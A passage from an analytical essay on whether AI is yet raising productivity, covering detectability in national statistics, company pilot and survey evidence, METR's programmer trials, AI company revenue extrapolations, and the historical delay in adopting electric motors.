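An effect of 0.3 points would never stand out, because 32 years of data show the normal rate of growth in output per hour only to within about 0.45 points either way. Even if economists knew the normal rate exactly, they would need 72 years of data to see the effect.

Most forecasts of AI's contribution are about this small. Economists at the bank BMO report that private-sector forecasters mostly expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, and that the Congressional Budget Office assumes about 0.1 points for TFP. Anthropic's researchers first estimated that the models of late 2025 could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, and in early 2026 lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2. If Anthropic's latest estimate is right and the full effect began in 2026, it might not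 be detectable in output per hour until the early 2030s.

The formula treats each year's growth as independent of the last, which makes a 1-point effect look easier to detect than it is. Productivity growth moves in long swings. It averaged 3.3 per cent over the eight years from 1998 to 2005, but only 0.9 per cent over the eight years from 2011 to 2018. A 1-point rise lasting nine years could therefore be another such swing.

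The computer boom is a useful check on the formula. Productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points in the mid-1990s, and by the formula a rise of that size takes four years to stand out. The San Francisco Fed economists use a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data only up to 1997, the estimated chance was rising, but the boom was still far from certain. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance is 57 per cent based on output per hour and 21 per cent based on TFP. The economists see a resemblance to the mid-1990s and call themselves cautiously optimistic.

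Output per hour grew by about 1 per cent a year from 2011 to 2019, with unusually little variation, and by 2.5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Compared with the earlier period alone, the increase is too large to attribute to chance. But growth rose by about as much in the 1990s and fell by more after 2005, both times without generative AI, so the size of the recent increase does not show what caused it.

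### Which effects the data exclude

Growth in output per hour from 2023 to 2025 was half a percentage point above its 1988–2019 average. With three years of data, the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so AI's contribution could have been anywhere from slightly negative to about 2 points a year. If normal growth is now 1.5 per cent, as it was between 2007 and 2019, the upper limit rises to about 2.5 points. Total factor productivity (TFP) puts the upper limit lower, at about 1.6 points, but it would miss gains that came from extra computing equipment.

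So the data rule out a contribution of 3 points a year over those three years. They also rule out anything close to the growth rates in the definitions of transformative AI, the lowest of which is a tripling of TFP growth. They cannot distinguish Furman's small estimate from zero, or the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from Anthropic's. Premise 1 is sound if "small" means less than about 2 points a year. But 2 points a year for three years would raise output per hour by 6 per cent, which few economists would call small.

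These limits apply to measured productivity. Syverson warns that the true gains could be larger, because official statistics treat much of what firms spend on reorganising around a new technology as a cost rather than an investment.

The productivity statistics average over years when most of the models in use were much weaker than those of late 2026. Only the last year or so is relevant to the newest models, and a single year's figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI had contributed 3 points, output per hour would have fallen by 0.6 per cent without it. In the 32 years before the pandemic it fell only once, by 0.2 per cent in 2011. A 3-point contribution in the past year is therefore very unlikely, but 1 or even 2 points would be hard to rule out.

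## Failed company pilots and disappointing trials

An effect too small to show up in national statistics may still be visible inside one company, where managers know who used AI and for what. Sceptics therefore often cite failed company projects and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Such results can mean that the model was too weak for the work, that the firm used a good model badly or hardly at all, or that the researchers' measure missed the gain.

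### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

In August 2025 newspapers around the world reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and the news contributed to a fall in technology shares. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They concluded that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return".

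In the chart behind this claim, the 95 per cent refers only to custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a specific task. Sixty per cent of the organisations had looked into such a tool, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. So 80 per cent had never run a pilot, as Wiblin (2026) pointed out, and about a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. The same chart shows 40 per cent of organisations successfully using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Challapally and colleagues gave this result little weight because they thought chatbots made individuals more productive without improving profits.

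Wiblin's corrected figure is not reliable either. The percentages appear to come from the 52 interviews, in which case about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. If three out of ten succeeded, the usual margin of error puts the true success rate between about 11 and 60 per cent. The sample was also not random, and companies that agree to discuss their AI projects may differ from those that refuse.

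The report's definition of success also changes. In one passage the 5 per cent are tools that "reached production". In another they are pilots "extracting millions in value", and a note under the chart defines them as tools that users or executives said had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin considers this a very high standard, because a project that breaks even, or will pay off next year, counts as a failure. But a remark from a user or executive was enough to meet it, so the count could be too high or too low.

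Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot, but they found that large companies needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use. A large company on its normal timetable could therefore count as a failure because it was still installing the tool. The researchers acknowledge that the short window may understate success.

The report attributes the failed pilots to a "learning gap", meaning that most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works, and says the quality of the models does not seem to be the problem. But in its survey of what stopped AI projects from growing, the most common obstacle was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concern about the quality of the models' output. According to Wiblin, the people who wrote the report were also developing or selling the remedy it recommends, AI agents with memory.

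One of the interviews shows that a single disappointment can have several causes. A corporate lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT, although the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. The fault there lay with the product. But she would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts either, because it forgot what clients preferred and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. That is a weakness of the AI itself, and Patel emphasised it when he argued that models could not yet replace knowledge workers.

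### How often ordinary IT projects fail

A 25 per cent success rate would not be unusual for company software. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, surveyed 365 IT managers for its first *CHAOS* report. Of their projects, 16 per cent had finished on time and on budget with all the planned features. Companies had cancelled 31 per cent, and the rest were late, over budget or incomplete. By 2015 Standish put the success rate at 29 per cent.

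The computer scientists Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef argued in 2010 that Standish measures how well managers forecast a project's cost, duration and features, not whether the software was useful. In a 2011 study of 1,471 IT projects, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found an average cost overrun of 27 per cent, which is less dismal than Standish's figures, but one project in six overran its budget by about 200 per cent.

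Companies run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work, so they should expect a higher share of pilots than of full projects to fail. The comparison can't show whether AI pilots do better or worse than other IT, but it shows that a high failure rate is poor evidence against a technology. Standish published its 16 per cent figure about a year before US productivity growth sped up in the computer boom.

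### What executives report

A much larger survey has fewer of these faults. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February. This is the four-country survey that Rogelberg reported. The researchers worked with central banks, which helped them recruit real executives without paying them to take part. For ten years, the American and British panels' answers about sales and jobs have closely tracked official figures.

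About nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment. To calculate the average productivity gain, the researchers counted gains of less than 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and larger ones as 7.5 per cent. They found that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent in three years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is close to Furman's estimate for the US economy.

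Low use partly explains this. The executives themselves used AI for an hour and a half a week, and American employees, surveyed separately, reported only slightly more, about 1.8 hours. But people would probably use AI for longer if it could do more of their work, so low use may itself be a sign of weak models.

Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which is also a blunt measure because it changes with demand, prices and staffing. If AI saved a firm's staff 1 per cent of their time, its finance director would struggle to see that in the sales figures and might sincerely answer that AI had no effect.

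The executives expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent, output rising by 0.8 per cent and employment falling by 0.7 per cent. Americans were the most optimistic, expecting productivity to rise by 2.25 per cent, or 0.75 points a year. Even that would not be a transformation, and by the formula in the previous section, a gain of that size would take about 18 years to stand out in national output per hour. The executives' past forecasts of their firms' sales and employment have been accurate, but only a year ahead and in mostly ordinary conditions. Yotzov and colleagues warn that AI is changing so fast that extrapolating from the recent past can lead to major errors.

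Other surveys from 2026 are somewhat more favourable. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives at typical US firms reported positive effects, though the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes mostly experimental or limited use among firms in the region around St Louis, but meaningful savings for those that use AI, especially on administrative work.

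What executives tell investors on earnings calls fits this picture. For the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan searched about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 listed US firms between 2000 and 2025. AI's share of all sentences about productivity rose from 1.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. But about 95 per cent of the AI sentences concerned the future, compared with 74 per cent of other sentences about productivity.

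*Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) finds that that 95 per cent has barely changed since 2023. If many firms were seeing gains from AI, we would expect executives to talk less about the future and more about results. Executives also like to impress investors, so it is telling that so few claimed any gains. Still, the share held steady while the total grew, so reports of actual gains grew too, though by the end of 2025 they made up less than 1 per cent of all sentences about productivity. Executives may also be more careful about the past than the future, because investors can check a claim about last year's results.

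Ozkan suggested to Lichtenberg that some real gains may be invisible, because whatever AI makes abundant also becomes cheap. Suppose an advertising agency uses AI to make twice as many adverts per employee, and competition halves the price of an advert. Its revenue per employee stays the same, so its executives might well report no effect. National statisticians adjust for falling prices, so they would count the extra adverts if their price index picked up the fall. Ozkan's point is therefore a better explanation for gains missing from company accounts than for gains missing from the national figures.

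### METR's trials with programmers

Surveys depend on people's guesses about how they would have managed without AI, while a randomised trial compares work done with and without it. The best-known trial comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

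Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The slowdown was real for these people and these tools, but the margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent, and programmers who know a project well probably have less to gain from help than newcomers. METR (2025) considered it a much more robust conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. This is a problem both for enthusiasts who rely on their own impressions and for sceptics who rely on executives' estimates. If people misjudged the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, there is little reason to trust anyone's estimate for a whole company.

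METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that this time AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new recruits, though both margins of error include zero.

The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because AI had become too popular to test this way. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

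Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them to nine and a half hours each and the other three to two hours each, which saves 27.5 per cent of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 5 per cent.

Nobody knows how large the bias was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, it estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent. That would be a valuable gain, but far smaller than the tenfold one that Chollet said people had expected.

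METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower answers when asked how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The two estimates can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one.

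Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

The newest experiment gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep the work that AI does best out of the study.

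This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. The result also compares one model with another, so it does not show how much either improves on working alone. But within a year, a newer model nearly doubled the speed of people who already had a good one. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

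Faster programmers do not necessarily give a company more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They compared firms that had just adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed correcting. The firms' procedures limited the gain, and the corrections suggest that the quality of the AI's code did too.

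### What a failed pilot says about the next model

A failed pilot can measure the current model accurately, but it is a guide to the next model only if the cause of the failure remains. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to enter an invoice and four minutes to check one entered by AI. If the AI gets one invoice in twenty wrong, the clerk has to check them all and redo the bad ones, which takes an average of 4.25 minutes per invoice. The firm saves 15 per cent of the clerk's time and may well abandon the pilot. If a later model gets only one in two thousand wrong, the firm might check just one invoice in ten. The average would then fall to about 24 seconds per invoice, and the saving would rise to 92 per cent.

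METR's returning programmers may have gone through a milder version of this. In the first trial, AI made participants 19 per cent slower. Less than a year later, it made the ten who came back about 18 per cent faster, though the size of the change is very uncertain with so few people.

Other causes of failure will remain even with a better model, such as staff who refuse to use new tools or managers who take months to approve anything. Long queues for code review could even grow if a new model writes more code without making fewer mistakes.

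The company evidence supports premise 1 for the period up to the end of 2025, when most firms had gained little. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Project NANDA finished its research in June 2025, the earnings calls stop at the end of that year, and the executives in the large survey were describing three years when most available models were far weaker. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If executives still report gains of a tenth of a point a year after working with much better models, sceptics will have a stronger case, because the age of the models will no longer explain the small gains.

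## Revenue, usage and adoption as rival evidence

Most surveys and trials of AI at work describe models that firms have since replaced. Sales figures are more current, and they reflect decisions rather than opinions. A firm may renew its AI contract even if its finance director doesn't know whether AI has raised productivity. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel used low revenue to argue that AI was far from human level. Revenue has since grown so fast that others cite it to argue the opposite.

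### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing with the US securities regulator showed revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on a person familiar with the accounts, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, adds details of the company's losses.

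| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Multiple of revenue a year earlier | 12.3 | about 2.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

A run rate converts recent sales into a yearly figure. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times a month's subscriptions (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI would not say how it calculates its own (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but later reports put its run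 rate at the end of that month at about $50 billion. Quarterly revenue is the safer figure to use because these estimates differ so much.

Even quarterly revenue is not quite comparable between companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue, whereas OpenAI, in some of its partnerships, would record $80.

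Multiplying the third-quarter figures by four gives the two companies a combined annual revenue of about $108 billion. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2025 gives about $21 billion, so their revenue grew roughly fivefold in a year.

Revenue can grow this much without noticeably changing productivity statistics. The increase was about $87 billion. If it had all come from American customers, and each extra dollar they spent had produced two dollars of extra output, US GDP would have been about half a per cent higher. That gain is far too small to detect in a single year's productivity figure.

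### Any use and intensive use

Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as use. In the 2025 survey that François Chollet cited, nearly half of US workers used large language models, but the American employees in Yotzov and colleagues' study averaged only about 1.8 hours of use a week. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly among firms, but that most use AI lightly or not at all.

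Anthropic's customer numbers give a rough idea of how rare heavy AI use is among firms. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, about the cost of one skilled employee, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The United States has around six million firms with employees, so even if all 11,900 customers were American, they would be only about one firm in 500. The true share of heavy users is higher, because other firms buy from OpenAI or Google, or use Anthropic's models inside another company's product. It is also rising quickly, since Anthropic had just over 950 customers spending at least $100,000 a year earlier.

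The share of people using AI is a poor guide to where the technology is going, because it cannot rise above 100 per cent. The share of US workers who use AI could only slightly more than double from its 2025 level, while one firm's spending on it could rise a hundredfold. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which usually means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Its total revenue rose about twelvefold, so most of the growth came from existing customers. A survey that asked only whether firms used AI would not have recorded that growth.

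OpenAI has far more customers, but most of them spend little. It has over 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers, or roughly $17 a month per paying user.

### What revenue leaves out and what inflates it

Free use adds little or nothing to revenue. If a family uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday in one hour instead of two, the AI company may earn a few cents from advertising.

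Paying customers also keep much of the benefit, and competition can increase their share. Suppose three companies offered AI workers as good as people earning $100,000 a year, and each AI worker cost $10,000 a year to run. The companies would undercut one another until the price was close to $10,000. AI could then be doing $10 trillion worth of work while the companies selling it took in $1 trillion in revenue. The price would stay higher if there were too few computers to meet demand, but revenue from human-level AI could still be less than the wages of the people it replaced.

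Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter. If customers had used the same amount of AI at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47. The effect could be much larger over several years. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell as quickly, customers would have to triple their use every year to keep revenue constant.

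Subsidy can also make revenue look too high. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Some customers would presumably buy less if prices covered all of that spending. But the loss includes research and the training of future models, so it does not prove that OpenAI sells its current models for less than they cost to run. Anthropic needs less subsidy. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated the company's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter, so the direct cost of serving customers was about 56 cents per dollar of revenue.

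Money can also circulate among AI companies. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of their money comes back to them as spending on cloud computing. This inflates the sales of cloud and chip companies more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue is more exposed to start-ups that depend on investors' money. If a start-up pays $15 million for AI models and sells the resulting coding tool for $10 million, investors are paying for a third of the models.

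Finally, firms may buy AI because they hope it will be useful later or fear falling behind. Many executives talk about AI's productivity gains almost entirely in the future tense, and some of their spending may be based on the same hope. Renewals are better evidence than first purchases because the customer has had time to find out whether the product works. Hope alone therefore can't easily explain a ninefold rise in spending by existing customers, though some of the increase could be waste that nobody has noticed yet.

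Subsidies and spending on hoped-for benefits might double AI companies' revenue, but free use, competition and falling prices could keep a much larger amount of value out of that revenue. Revenue therefore probably understates how useful AI is.

### Patel's factor of ten thousand

Patel's factor of ten thousand was too large, and correcting it requires a figure for knowledge workers' wages. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated total wages for remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and remote jobs account for 46 per cent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

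In the third quarter of 2025, shortly before Patel wrote, $20 trillion was about 960 times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 190.

A thousandfold gap still supports Patel's view of the models of 2025, but a gap that shrinks to a fifth of its size in a year is weak evidence that human-level AI is far away.

### Extrapolating to the wage bill

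If revenue grows by the same multiple every year, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(annual multiple)

Revenue would take about 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $10 trillion, if it tripled each year, and 6.6 years if it doubled. The table starts from the actual figure of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Annual multiple | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
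|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (both companies over the past year) | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.6 (OpenAI over the past year) | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 12.9 |

The date when revenue reaches the target depends far more on the growth rate than on the target itself. Doubling the target adds only five months if revenue grows 5.2-fold a year, and a year if revenue doubles annually, so Erdil's estimate of wages doesn't need to be exact. But slowing annual growth from 5.2-fold to 1.5-fold moves the date from late 2029 to 2039.

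Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Its run rate had passed $47 billion by May (Willison, 2026), about five times its level at the end of 2025. From May to the end of October, it rose by only about 70 per cent. In its filing, the company warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

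Some of the slowdown came from competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter to an impressive OpenAI model, unpopular releases of its own and perhaps a seasonal lull. OpenAI's growth picked up in the same quarter, then stalled for two months. Forlini links the stall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. When customers switch between the two companies, neither company's growth is a good measure of overall demand for AI. Their combined run rate rose from about $121 billion to $131 billion in October, and would grow 2.6-fold in a year if it kept rising at that rate.

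Customers' budgets are a more lasting limit. A firm whose AI bill rises from $1 million to $9 million may find the money in its software budget. If the bill rises ninefold again, to $81 million, it will probably have to take the money from payroll, which makes sense only if AI can replace staff or bring in a lot of new business. Revenue can therefore grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion only if AI becomes able to do a large share of human work, so extrapolating this growth partly assumes the capability it is supposed to predict.

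Computing power also limits how fast revenue can grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its existing commitments, almost all for computing, by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $106 billion a year. If Anthropic used all of that computing to serve customers and kept PitchBook's 44 per cent margin, it could support about $190 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic would pass that level if its revenue tripled within a year. More efficient models would let the same computers serve more customers, and the company can sign contracts for more computing, but suppliers need time to build chips, data centres and power stations.

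Investors did not expect revenue to keep tripling. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion earlier in 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 50 to 60 per cent a year from its third-quarter level, close to the slowest growth rate in the table. In early December Anthropic's shares traded 45 per cent above their initial price, so investors may since have become more optimistic.

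### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

In April 2025, Erdil, then working at the research organisation Epoch AI, made the most detailed argument for long timelines based on revenue. His median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and he gave a 30 per cent chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil began by asking which trend to extrapolate. AI was becoming more impressive every year, but nobody knew how impressive it had to be to do every remote job. Wages' share of the US economy had barely moved, and extrapolating from that would imply a century or more. Erdil thought revenue was the most reliable guide, and chose Nvidia's because the chip maker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to technology companies as well as AI laboratories. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

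Erdil did not expect that to happen. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he considered much too pessimistic. He settled on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. His precedent for a slowdown was internet companies, whose worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000 but was still below $10 trillion in 2025.

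Erdil's slowdown makes the date projected from the 2026 figures much later. At last year's pace, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI doubles about every five months, and would reach $20 trillion after seven and a half doublings, or 3.2 years. If the growth rate falls by 30 per cent after each doubling, every doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 14 years, around 2040. That is also Erdil's more recent median date for full automation, though the match may be a coincidence.

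On the 2026 figures, the two companies reach $20 trillion in less than five years if the growth rate falls by only 10 per cent after each doubling. This contradicts Erdil's claim that the exact size of the slowdown did not matter because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines.

He also examined how much AI companies earned from each chip. In early 2025 the world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That came to about $10,000 per chip a year, close to the world's average output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved greatly, so the industry had grown by adding chips. At that rate, earning $20 trillion a year would take two billion chips.

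Anthropic's latest accounts are compatible with this. Its adjusted costs rose by about 55 per cent in the third quarter, faster than its revenue, though partly because it rented computers at short notice and high prices. Each chip can still do more useful work while revenue per chip stays constant. If better models let one chip do three times as much and competition cuts prices by two-thirds, revenue per chip stays the same and customers get the benefit.

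Another reason Erdil expected AI to need a great deal of computing was Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly are very hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but Erdil put their advantage at less than tenfold on the longer research tasks of early 2025. He therefore assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing as the brains of the workers it replaced.

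At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. That equalled four million human brains if one brain performs 10¹⁵, a very uncertain estimate. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, with chips improving at their usual rate and $10 trillion of spending a year, the total would be about ten times the capacity of all human brains. But replacing remote workers requires matching only their brains, and only during working hours. If a tenth of the world's people did such work, AI would have more than a hundred times the necessary computing by then. On Erdil's assumptions, computing might stop being the obstacle well before the 20 years were up.

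His forecast also assumes that AI will not greatly speed up its own development before it has automated much of the economy. He gave only about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold within a decade without a large increase in computing hardware. If it did, past revenue would be a poor guide to the date.

### When the level and the growth rate disagree

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is about half of one per cent of Erdil's $20 trillion figure for the wage bill. A reader who considers only that share will conclude that AI does very little of the world's remote work and may infer that transformation is decades away, but the fivefold growth, taken alone, would lead them to expect revenue to match the wage bill before 2030.

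The current level of revenue is better evidence about the present than about the future. If revenue grew fivefold every year until it reached the target, it would be less than 1 per cent of the target three years beforehand. We would therefore expect low revenue both shortly before a very rapid transformation and in a world where AI becomes a large but ordinary software industry.

Fast revenue growth could mislead too. In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, because each advance would reveal another missing ability. If revenue only doubles each year, Anthropic and OpenAI will pass $200 billion in 2027. They could do that by selling better tools to programmers and office workers, even if the next tenfold increase depended on an ability their models still lacked.

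More data should help separate these possibilities. If the past year's growth continues, the two companies' annual revenue will be about $560 billion in the third quarter of 2027, compared with about $420 billion under Erdil's slowdown. Accounting differences could obscure much of that gap. A year later the figures would be about $2.9 trillion and $0.9 trillion, a gap too large for accounting differences to hide.

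## Whether slow adoption explains the missing gains

Low revenue and flat productivity could mean that AI cannot yet do much, or that it can already do a great deal but firms have been slow to use it. Premise 3 rules out the second explanation because it assumes that a very useful technology shows up quickly in output and spending, but electricity took about forty years.

### How factories adopted electricity

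The economic historian Paul David drew the comparison in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", while economists were still puzzling over Solow's remark. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. In 1900 there were very few signs that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's retelling of the paper.

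Much of the delay came from how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine and put each machine where a belt could reach it, even if the work had to travel back and forth through the building.

When factory owners first bought electric motors, they usually put one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts. They gained almost nothing, because the work still moved through the building as before. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how, without the heavy shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

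Unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, spread in the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change from shaft-driven machinery to unit drive from 1880 to 1930, and treats the energy saved as less important than the extra output factories got from their workers and equipment. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes a marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new factories that used unit drive.

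*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners waited because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. A mill owner in 1900 had already paid for the old building, so a new one had to save enough to cover the full cost of building it. It often made sense to keep the old mill until it wore out.

A better motor would not have shortened this delay much, so the delay is weak evidence of how good motors were. If AI resembles the electric motor, small gains four years after the release of ChatGPT are no surprise. The equivalent year for electricity is 1886, four years after the first power station opened.

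### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics while it is happening, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but if staff then spend months redesigning their work around it, statisticians mostly record the hours and miss the value of the new way of working.

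A hypothetical firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and reorganise the firm around AI by putting its records in order, writing new procedures and retraining their colleagues. Sales fall to $9 million a year while total hours stay the same. But if the ten people's work is worth what they would otherwise have sold, the firm is also making an unrecorded investment of $1 million a year. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise sales to $10.5 million.

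| Year | Sales | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per hour, against the start | Output per hour with the investment included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.0m | none | | |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | −10% | no change |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | −10% | no change |
| 3 | $10.5m | none | +5% | +5% |

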